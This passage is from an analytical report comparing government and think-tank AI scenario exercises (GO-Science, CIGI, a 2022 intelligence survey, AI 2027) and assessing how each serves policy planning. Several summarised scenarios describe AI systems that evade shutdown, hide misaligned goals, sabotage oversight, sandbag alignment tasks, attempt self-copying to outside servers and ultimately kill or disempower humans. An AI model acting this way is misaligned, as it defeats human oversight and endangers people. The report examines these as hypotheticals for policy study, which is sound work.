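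| Slow Burn | Slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Takes off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives, but an annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, which looks like a mistake. A 5 for displacement means that AI replaces large numbers of workers, so a high score isn't always good. The scores are also relative to what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. A 1 for capability still means much better AI than in mid-2026, and a 5 for security still leaves some malicious use. The bottom of the capability scale has moved up a long way since 2023, so it is risky to compare scores across the two sets.

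The middle trajectory, in which AI in 2030 can complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer, looks cautious. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 14 times the 12 hours that METR measured. If the length of tasks doubles about every seven months, as in GO-Science's annex, models would reach month-long tasks in spring 2028. The two METR figures in GO-Science's introduction imply a doubling about every three months, which would bring the date forward to early 2027. At either rate, "continued" progress would reach that level well before 2030. However, METR measured well-defined software tasks, and GO-Science warns against extrapolating from any single benchmark to messier work.

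### Two slow futures

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because developers run short of computing power, good data and new ideas. AI shares fall, many start-ups collapse, and British growth dips, but there is no recession. AI writes nearly all computer code, but skilled people are still better at negotiating, setting goals and other open-ended work. Companies give AI little autonomy, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. Hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters online, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship and romance.

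This is a mixed scenario of the "less change than expected" kind. Its slowdown comes after 2028, so the acceleration that Epoch AI measured in 2026 doesn't count against it as it does against CFG's Plateau.

In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but the slowdown comes from a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models, which are cheaper and need less computing power. Small companies can adapt these models to their own needs, and countries such as Britain depend less on the United States. But Chinese systems become the default in most of the world, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

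The gains and harms are both substantial, so this too is a mixed scenario. However, operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, and some of these rogue systems have gathered resources, evaded shutdown and become more capable over time. GO-Science doesn't say whether anybody stops them. A civil servant using the scenario would do well to ask, because if nobody does, Open Frontier could be the early part of a threat scenario.

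### The same technology with different results

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have practically the same AI, and GO-Science describes its abilities in nearly identical words. The scenarios differ in who controls the technology and what employers do with it.

In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead the field. Dangerous incidents have pushed allied governments to agree on safety standards, and researchers have made good progress on keeping AI under control. Laws, habits and a shortage of computing power keep humans involved in most tasks. The shortage inconveniences companies but slows automation enough for the labour market to adjust. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of employing fewer people. Wages rise, and patients get better care.

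GO-Science added this scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, which the 2023 set deliberately did not do. To make room for it, GO-Science merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" and "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge" into "Take-Off".

Augmented Growth is the only redemption scenario in either set, and it is a restrained one. GO-Science suggests that the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year, whereas the world economy grows by 7% a year in CFG's "Licensed utopia". Many workers in Augmented Growth also lose skills and can't do their jobs when the AI fails. The scenario is only provisionally a redemption if that requires lasting benefit, since GO-Science adds that AI may not go on complementing workers and that dangerous systems could still spread because the standards are hard to enforce.

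This scenario also does not fully follow the policy-off rule. The allies that agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, so the British government has evidently acted. It is also hard to see how public services could improve so much without any government decisions. If the experts of 2023 were right that good outcomes need intervention, a good scenario would be expected to include some. But this makes the scenario harder to use for stress-testing, because a team considering whether Britain should back international standards would find that Britain already does so in the scenario.

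In Transformation Economy, two American companies control nearly the whole market, and an AI system costs far less than a person doing the same job. From 2029, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and unemployment rises to a level typical of a recession. People without wages spend less, and much of the profit goes abroad, so Britain gets little of the growth that such capable AI should bring. Members of the public had raised the same worry about one of the 2023 scenarios, wondering how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend.

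AI in this scenario is mostly safe and health care improves, so "mixed" is a fair label for Britain as a whole, but it fits hardly anyone's individual experience. The outcome is close to a redemption for shareholders in the two American companies, while a young accountant who can't find a first job would probably see it as closer to a threat.

### Take-Off

Take-Off has some of the best outcomes of any of the scenarios and most of the worst. From 2029, AI automates research into AI, so each generation of systems helps to build a better one. The leading systems outperform experts at almost everything and make decades of scientific progress in years. The British economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom.

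The most advanced system has also acquired unintended goals. During training it developed a tendency to resist human control and seek influence. It hides this tendency and secretly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks like an isolated fault and each repair seems to work. Its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to check.

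In this scenario, the United States and China are in an arms race, so officials dismiss safety concerns and put the AI system in charge of critical infrastructure. People routinely approve its advice because it is nearly always good and increasingly hard to understand. The same abilities that let the system produce new drugs also let it deceive people about its goals, and the benefits give everyone a reason not to examine it closely.

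Take-Off is the threat scenario of the set, but it contains no catastrophe. The story stops in 2030 with the AI in position, very high unemployment and very fast economic growth, which on their own would make it a mixed scenario. It belongs with the threats because of where it seems to be heading. GO-Science says, only in the outlook to 2040, that the system could resort to extreme measures, and that in the most extreme case this could pose an existential threat.

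GO-Science lowered the safety score from 4 in Knife Edge to 1 in Take-Off, which fixed the mismatch between score and story but removed a useful uncertainty. Nobody in Knife Edge knew whether the system was dangerous, and real officials wouldn't know either, but readers of Take-Off know for certain that it is. A team using Take-Off should therefore ask what it would do if it had seen only the leaked memo and the apparently successful repairs.

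Take-Off also differs from Transformation Economy in how unemployment affects growth. Mass unemployment cancels out most of the growth in Transformation Economy, whereas in Take-Off unemployment is even higher but wealthy people's spending and heavy investment keep the economy growing fast. Both outcomes are possible, but they depend on assumptions about who receives the profits and where they spend them, so a Treasury official shouldn't treat either scenario as an economic estimate. GO-Science says further modelling is under way.

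### How departments can use the scenarios, and how one did

GO-Science hopes the whole government will use the 2026 scenarios as a common starting point. Besides backcasting, it recommends stress-testing a policy against all five. For each scenario, a team asks what would make the policy easier or harder to deliver, whether it would look like a success in 2030, who would gain and lose, and what the government would have to start, stop or change now.

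In Slow Burn, few people would need a scheme that retrained office workers to supervise AI. The same scheme would do well in Augmented Growth, where many of the new jobs involve directing teams of AI agents. In Transformation Economy, it would leave most of its students unprepared for the new jobs, which mostly require manual skill or human contact. This test suggests that the government should fund courses that colleges can change quickly, though it doesn't show which future to expect.

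Teams can also test a plan against shocks that no scenario includes. GO-Science suggests asking what would happen if a trusted policy failed, if a familiar trend stopped, or if something unexpected occurred, such as everyone supporting common safety standards.

According to GO-Science, departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios and regularly ask for them. The only detailed example is from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the 2026 framework to examine its own plans. The department assumed AI would be highly capable and asked how the health and care system would deploy and govern it. It chose the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and other experts to check and improve them. GO-Science describes this process but doesn't report any resulting policy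 changes.

The department's choice of scenarios is questionable. It left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier because they don't assume advanced AI, but they are also the two scenarios in which public attitudes discourage some uses of AI in health care. A health department planning to rely on AI has good reason to consider what would happen if patients didn't want it.

### No likelihoods, but some expectations

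GO-Science declines to say how likely any of the scenarios is. It argues that calculating probabilities can't remove the uncertainty when even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. It also expects the future to combine elements of several scenarios or move from one to another, which would make separate probabilities hard to define.

Some of GO-Science's key findings are forecasts, however. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at that level. GO-Science therefore seems to consider this scenario less likely than some of the other four, although it never says so.

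GO-Science acknowledges other weaknesses. It says the 2023 set may have missed some evidence because it was prepared in a rush before the summit. In the 2026 set, none of the six uncertainties is directly about society, so teams interested in loneliness, inequality or the quality of work have to add much of the detail themselves. Shortages of energy and computing power could matter in more futures than the scenarios suggest. Public trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if it led the government to intervene, but the policy-off rule excludes that intervention.

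The most important limitation is GO-Science's general assumption that people will use AI more as it gets better, though it acknowledges that they might not. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The 2023 set included a scenario in which AI was very capable but little used, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for adoption. It disappeared in the merger that produced Take-Off.

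Losing that one was unfortunate. According to GO-Science's own evidence, only about a quarter of British firms use AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms do. If a government counts on AI for economic growth, the technology could succeed while most employers hardly change. Neither Slow Burn nor Augmented Growth would have prepared the government for that.

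## Two exercises built around threats

By 2026, the British government had added a hopeful scenario to balance its set. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026) chose the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* mainly to highlight dangers that governments had neglected. Their report grew out of a workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. The participants, about 30 in all, included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from AI companies.

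### From thirty combinations to five scenarios

Cass-Beggs and da Mota used three drivers. The first is how far AI gets by 2030, with five values from a stall to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The second is whether people can reliably control the most advanced systems, and the third is whether the frontier has many developers, two or only one. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations.

They favoured extreme combinations, which are harder to handle and get less attention. They left out worlds that stop at AGI because a developer with human-level AI could run many fast copies of it and would soon have superintelligence. They think people are very unlikely to control a superintelligence by 2030, but they included two worlds where this happens because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

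| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Human control | Developers in front | Main risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | Reliable | Many | Malicious use; decline through slow adoption |
| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but not all | Mostly reliable | Many | Displacement of human decision-making; decline through slow adoption |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligence | Reliable | Two or more | War between AI powers |
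| Hyperpower | Superintelligence | Reliable | One | Tyranny by a single actor |
| Rogue ASI | Superintelligence | None | One or more | Loss of control |

CIGI's overview gives five of the six risks a scenario each. The sixth, decline through slow adoption, comes up in both of the slower scenarios.

In AI Stall, AI is cheap, dependable and everywhere. The economy grows and governments can afford to retrain people who lose their jobs, but criminals and terrorists also have better tools. In Precarious Precipice, countries that adopt AI too slowly fall behind richer and better-armed rivals, while those that adopt it too quickly hand over so many decisions to AI that people hardly matter in politics or the economy. No country can settle on a sensible pace alone, because its competitors would overtake it. Both scenarios are mixed, since growth is very high in Precarious Precipice too. Part of that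 scenario is already dated, because its AI agents complete coding tasks that take an expert several hours or days, a range that real agents had reached by February 2026, according to METR's measurements.

Hypercompetition has two versions, one with five rival companies and one with the American and Chinese governments. Neither government can be sure of winning a war, so they may settle into a stable stand-off, but a miscalculation could start a catastrophic conflict first. In Hyperpower, one company or government pulls far enough ahead to sabotage everyone else's projects. In theory it could share the benefits with all of humanity, but a small faction could also use the AI system to make its own rule permanent. CIGI describes what might go wrong in these two worlds but doesn't specify how they end.

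Rogue ASI is the only scenario that definitely ends in catastrophe. The system pretends to be loyal and helps people with medicine and technology until it no longer needs them, much as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. Then it destroys or disempowers them.

The workshop discussions of Hyperpower show how much a threat label can depend on who controls the superintelligence. Participants argued about whether the United States would solve the world's problems if it had the only one. When they imagined China having it instead, some called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody named a benefit. Asked what Canada should do if its alliance with the United States weakened, some suggested hoping to be on the Americans' good side.

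### Preparing for the hardest cases first

Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to focus on the fastest and most dangerous trajectories, because governments are least ready for these, there is credible evidence that they are possible, and the stakes are enormous. Even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, they argue, it would be irresponsible to have no plan. The 5% is an illustration, not an estimate, and it refers to the technology arriving. The chance of a disaster would be lower.

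Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide policies into "no regrets" measures, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. They recommend implementing both as soon as possible, because they think AI could advance too suddenly for the more cautious approach of carrying out the no-regrets measures and keeping the bets ready in case they are needed. They describe the cost as relatively modest.

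The no-regrets measures, such as secure computer systems, better detection of new diseases and protection for whistleblowers, are useful even if superintelligence never arrives, as in AI Stall. One participant compared them to wheelchair ramps, which also help people with prams.

The bets are harder to judge because CIGI gives no estimate of how much any measure would reduce the danger. Suppose superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving, and preparation would cut the chance of catastrophe in that case from 50% to 40%. Preparation then has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. One chance in 200 of averting a world war, or something worse, is worth a great deal of money. But for some measures the reduction may be close to zero. Workshop participants suggested citizen defence brigades against a rogue superintelligence, yet CIGI itself says it is most likely too late to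 stop such a system once it can outthink humanity.

Several of the bets would also have drawbacks. One bet for AI Stall is to remove regulatory barriers so that people adopt AI quickly, while one for Precarious Precipice is an international limit on how far societies automate. Fast adoption is compatible with a ban on AI in nuclear command, but it is hard to combine with a general cap on automation. CIGI also suggests putting AI companies under democratic state control before they build a superintelligence. That might prevent corporate rule, but a rival country could see it as the start of a state-run race, and participants listed nationalisation among the possible sources of geopolitical tension.

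The most ambitious proposal is to prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The drawbacks of a ban depend on facts nobody knows yet. If such systems are out of reach, a ban requires monitoring but sacrifices little else. If developers could build and control them, it delays new medicines and economic growth. If developers could build them but not control them, the ban is worth almost any sacrifice. CIGI doubts that methods of control will be ready in time, which makes the ban look well worth its drawbacks. Someone more hopeful about control could read the same five scenarios and reject the ban.

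So the case for preparing is much stronger than the case for implementing everything now. A government can draft an agreement, decide who would act in an emergency and monitor AI capabilities fairly cheaply, and it can drop these measures if they turn out to be unnecessary, but it can't recover ten years of growth that it gave up by mistake.

Canada is unlikely to build these systems itself, but RAS-NSA (2026) argues in a Canadian policy paper that a country that will not build AGI has all the more reason to plan for it. Planning makes sense, but it won't let Canada stop American or Chinese developers. CIGI proposes that other governments lay the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

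### A survey of dangers from 2022

CIGI chose its scenarios by judgement. In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey tried to derive theirs from a survey. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which is part of the American intelligence community.

They described the future of AI with 14 drivers, such as when advanced AI arrives, how suddenly it improves and who develops it. Each driver has three or four possible values, called conditions. The paper gives the total number of conditions as 47, but its appendix lists 46. The appendix must be right, because four drivers with four conditions and ten with three give the paper's figure of 15,116,544 combinations (4⁴ × 3¹⁰).

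Kilian and colleagues approached universities, AI companies with safety teams, organisations that study existential risk, and online forums about AI alignment. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. The respondents included AI practitioners, academics, data scientists and scholars of existential risk, and Kilian and colleagues acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample. Recruiting among people who already worried about AI probably raised the scores for danger too.

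On the worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures*, respondents chose one of five likelihood bands: 0–10%, 11–40%, 41–60%, 61–90% or 91–100%. They rated impact on a five-step scale from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease" security. *Scenario Mapping*, another version of the form, had slightly different bands and an impact scale from "high positive" to "high negative". The paper reports averages, with impact scored from 0 to 1, where higher means more disruptive.

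| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 42% | 0.78 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 66% | 0.59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 43% | 0.34 |
| Fast takeoff, within days at most | 45% | 0.88 |
| Slow takeoff, over decades | 33% | 0.20 |
| One company or government project has it | 38% | 0.75 |
| Leading companies in several countries have it | 66% | 0.56 |
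| AI systems seek power | 65% | 0.84 |

Respondents mostly gave the more disruptive conditions middling or low likelihoods. Power-seeking was the exception, scoring high for both likelihood and impact. Failure to align AI's goals also scored high, at 74% for likelihood and 0.70 for impact.

The percentages aren't probabilities. The likelihoods of the three periods in which advanced AI might first arrive add up to 151%, even though it can't first arrive both in under 20 years and in over 40. In *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, Kilian had told potential participants that the project was not a forecast.

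Kilian and colleagues then scored each pair of conditions by averaging the two likelihoods, which made the numbers even harder to interpret. AGI had 51% and a competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race to develop AI, had 55%, so the pair got 53%. But the chance of both happening can't be higher than the chance of the less likely one, which is 51% here. If the two were independent, it would be about 28%. The averages can help sort pairs into groups, but they don't measure how likely a future is.

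An algorithm then sorted 1,120 pairs into four groups with similar scores, and the team wrote a future for each:

- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward, AI improves slowly and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- In Accelerating Change, AI companies gain power faster than institutions can adapt.
- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, many modest AI systems interact and become hard to control.
- In Emergence, an arms race leads to a sudden jump in ability and a system that seeks power.

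Conditions with similar scores don't necessarily fit together in one scenario. In Accelerating Change, safety standards and governance improve even though rival blocs are competing for dominance, and the paper doesn't explain why. CFG's rules, despite their faults, did address whether the parts of a scenario were consistent with each other.

### What later surveys found

The 2022 results are now dated. Kilian and colleagues cited the image generator DALL-E 2 as a recent milestone, and their respondents thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive between roughly 2042 and 2062. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reported a 2026 survey of 111 national security professionals, whose median best guess for AGI was 2032. The two groups had different backgrounds and answered different questions, so the gap doesn't measure a change in opinion. Still,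 2032 falls well inside the "under 20 years" period, which scored only 42% in 2022.

In the later survey, a third of respondents expected AI to escape human control irreversibly within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed 10 million or more people.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) also improved on the method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds, so that the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. They estimated each risk's probability of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if organisations took no new measures. With practical measures in place, five still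 exceeded 10%.

Comparing those two cases gives a government an estimate of what action would achieve, which neither CIGI nor Kilian and colleagues provided. The threshold is very broad, though. A cyberattack that cost $101 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, and so would a war that killed two million people.

### Warning signs and missing benefits

People who set out to imagine failure can find paths to it that a more balanced exercise might miss. Participants in the Hyperpower discussion realised that a war could start even if no superintelligence exists, because a government that believes its rival is about to have one may strike first while it still can. This gives governments a reason to set up ways of checking rumours about a rival's progress now, even if they think superintelligence is decades away.

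Threat scenarios also help planners decide what to watch. CIGI's participants wanted governments to monitor AI capabilities and agree in advance on how to respond when a system crosses a threshold. They also noted that a country might keep its superintelligence secret, in which case the first sign would be an unexplained run of successes in medicine, trade and technology. Kilian planned 129 tentative indicators to track his conditions over time. These ideas still have to be turned into a usable alarm, because CIGI doesn't specify the thresholds, and a false alarm could provoke the first strike that participants feared.

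A set of threats doesn't give planners a good description of success. The national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology survey defined success largely as avoiding a catastrophe. A world that never got anything useful out of AI would meet that standard. Kilian and colleagues considered Balancing Act preferable to their other futures because AI disrupts so little in it, even though it has protectionism, sporadic wars and increasingly complex cyberattacks.

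CIGI describes an attractive future only in its footnotes, where Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments could agree to stop short of AGI and keep using the AI they already had. They think this world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than the one in Precarious Precipice, though hard to maintain. Their proposal to prevent AGI until its risks are tolerable would lead to a world like this, so this world deserved its own scenario, with an account of how rival governments reached the agreement and what kept them in it.

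A set of scenarios that includes only threats also hides what people may lose through caution. *AI and the falling sky*, a journal article on existential risk, argues that focusing on such risks means dismissing AI's possible "existential benefits". If a restriction delayed a cure by five years, the patients who died waiting would not appear in any of CIGI's lists of risks. The experts who worked with Saeri and colleagues estimated how much harm the measures would prevent, but not what people would give up for them. Similarly, if the café couple listed only the ways they could go bankrupt, they would probably buy better insurance, but the list wouldn't help them decide whether to open a second café.

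## AI 2027: one story with two endings

CFG and GO-Science each wrote a set of scenarios and declined to say how likely any of them was. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) instead tells one story, month by month, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The story splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its makers. In one ending AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other people begin to settle the solar system.

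### Writing one period at a time

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he then founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel to his 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like". He got many things wrong in the earlier scenario, but more than a year before ChatGPT came out, he anticipated American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in writing before they answer.

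For AI 2027, the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the draft and started again, repeating this several times. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play the governments and companies involved, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In the story, AI does much of the research from 2027, so past trends are a poorer guide from then on. The team thought the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

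This method requires every event to follow from the one before, instead of using a grid of drivers and rules for discarding combinations. Its advantage is that it exposes gaps that a list of drivers can hide. But readers of the finished story see only two of the many branches that Kokotajlo and colleagues explored.

The team wrote the "race" ending first and says it wasn't aiming for any particular outcome. It then added the "slowdown" ending to show "a more hopeful way things could end". The AI Futures Project's *Footnotes* to the scenario says this was harder because the writers had to reach a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation". In Börjeson and colleagues' terms, the race ending is predictive and the slowdown ending is partly normative. The slowdown ending is the team's best guess about how humans would stay in control, assuming they do.

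### From coding agents to a committee

The leading company in the story is OpenBrain, a fictional American company. It concentrates on building AI that speeds up AI research, because each improvement helps produce the next. AI 2027 measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means researchers with AI make as much progress on algorithms in one week as they would in a week and a half without it.

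| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| August 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

OpenBrain's AI workforce grows much faster than its pace of research. In March 2027, the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Research goes only four times faster, because programming is only part of it. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and a shortage of chips for experiments is the main thing holding it back.

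Meanwhile, in mid-2026, the Chinese government starts merging its AI companies' research under a fictional company called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2. From then on, American officials weigh every proposed delay against the risk of losing to China, and by the autumn DeepCent is only two months behind.

Agent-4's training rewards it for completing difficult tasks. Training is also supposed to make it honest, but outside a few areas where answers are easy to check, there is no way to distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up valuing success and treating the company's rules as an annoyance. It plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

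Two findings count against Agent-4, though each could have an innocent explanation. It gets better at some alignment tasks when random noise is added to it, which suggests that it had been holding back on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover during unrelated work. In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks an internal memo about the findings to the New York Times, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders.

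### Two changed votes

Some researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause would give up the lead over China. The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the race ending, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. The story is the same until the vote, so the two endings differ at first only in how two of the ten members vote.

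Even the second vote does not shut Agent-4 down at once. OpenBrain locks the memory that copies of Agent-4 share, so they have to communicate in English, which people and weaker AI systems can read. Agent-4 doesn't fight back, which is a little hard to believe of a system that outthinks its overseers. The reason may be that it is much better at research than at company politics.

The vote depends on the luck of catching such a system, and Kokotajlo and colleagues found it "very plausible" that nobody would. The committee would then have had no warning to consider. Anyone who wants the slowdown to be possible therefore has to act before the vote, for example by protecting whistleblowers, one of CIGI's no-regrets measures.

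### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. The new system is so useful that officials consult it for hours every day. China offers major concessions in return for a pause, but the American president refuses because he thinks the United States is winning. By the end of 2027, humans have probably lost their last chance to keep control, although hardly anyone realises it.

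Life then gets much better for a while. The economy booms, displaced workers receive generous incomes, and most diseases become curable. The United States and China build up new arsenals, then agree in 2029 to replace their AI systems with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It is presented as serving both countries but is actually a compromise between two AI systems that care about neither. In mid-2030 it decides that humans are in the way, infects most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

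Consensus-1, which serves the goals of Agent-4 and its Chinese counterpart, ends up in power. This is plainly a threat ending, but many readers would have taken the story for a redemption if it had stopped in January 2030. Some of CFG's and GO-Science's stories stop at about that point, so a comfortable final scene is weak evidence that things turned out well.

### The slowdown ending

OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside experts, who isolate copies of Agent-4 and question each about its past research. The copies can no longer agree on a story, so they contradict one another. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which has to reason in English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by that time. It is misaligned too, but it can't plot without the researchers noticing. By reading its reasoning, they work out a better training method, and in January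 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned.

To protect its lead, the United States effectively closes the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. The president then chooses to race China after all. Even in this "slowdown" ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only six months after the vote.

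The American system and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, negotiate a peace treaty that summer. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and secretly betrays its own government in exchange for some of the resources in space. By 2030, poverty is disappearing, many diseases have cures, and a bloodless coup with AI help has brought elections to China. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. A Chinese official could reasonably see this redemption as a national defeat.

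The Oversight Committee holds the real power. By now it has 10 to 20 members, about half technology executives and half government officials, including the president. It allows a mostly fair election in 2028, partly because its members support different candidates and can read one another's conversations with the AI. An appendix describes two possibilities for who rules in the long run. The committee may pass control to Congress and eventually to the public, or it may use the AI to end democracy and keep power indefinitely. AI 2027 presents both as plausible.

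### How the hopeful ending lost its label

In 2025, the team expected the slowdown ending to turn out very well for most people in the long run, though it didn't endorse many of the choices in that ending and thought the technical assumptions were optimistic. In July 2026, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel, written as a recommendation, described AI 2027's prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". Extinction is the race ending, so the concentration of power must be the slowdown, which had been the hopeful ending.

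The new description matches one of the appendix's two answers and leaves out the other, in which the committee gives up its power. According to the sequel, even if a company succeeds in aligning its AI, a tiny group or a single person would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The 2025 text already included that danger, but the change in emphasis was enough to move the same events from redemption to something close to lasting tyranny.

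Planners would be safer treating AI 2027 as having three endings: extinction, a committee that keeps its power, and a committee that gives it up. A government that tests its plans only against the story's two original endings would learn something about AI safety, but not how to get power back from ten or twenty people who have no need to return it.

### How the forecast has fared

Unlike most scenarios, AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions to be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the story. A pace of 1 means equally fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion in October, six months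 after publication. Dividing two months by six gives a pace of about a third.

In February 2026, the AI 2027 team estimated that overall progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, based on an average across categories of predictions. Across individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median 84%, though the team considers these worse indicators. One score depends on which version of the forecast is used. The length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.

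The individual results were mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the team predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The prediction of how much AI would boost AI research received a very low score, but the graders explained in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the starting boost. The AI Futures Project said on its own blog that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

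Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026. A month later, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90%. But by then the team had dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, which contained the SWE-bench miss, so some of the rise may reflect the change in predictions rather than faster progress. The team is also assessing its own predictions, although it published a spreadsheet of the 2025 predictions and results that anyone can check.

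A slower pace mainly shifts the dates. AI 2027 places the transition from full automation of coding to superintelligence in 2027, and that year starts about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, those 21 months become 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months, and the transition falls between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

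### Changing timelines

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI to arrive (their mode), but their medians, the years by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Someone could, for example, give 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15% and 2029 10%, and spread the other 55% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is then 2027, but this person thinks AGI will probably arrive after 2029. The team explained this in a footnote at publication and moved the explanation to the foreword in November 2025, after misunderstandings that were predictable given the title.

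The forecast dates then moved later, and afterwards earlier again. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI reaches that milestone when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The August update shortened the timelines slightly again, and made clear that they assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. If a government slowed development, a later date wouldn't by itself show that the forecasters had misjudged the technology.

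FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped with the original timeline, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times longer to arrive than the other forecasters expected. Six months after publication, it still defended a "not-so-fast" position, quoting the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who said the bottleneck for coding agents was "actually making it work". Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that by November 2026 experts had come to think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research.

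Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey in which forecasters, like the AI 2027 team, expected higher SWE-bench scores than models achieved. The respondents also underestimated the leading developers' combined revenue by about half. The AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, so it isn't fully independent, but it suggests that the team's errors on test scores weren't unique to its theory.

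### Why the grade doesn't favour either ending

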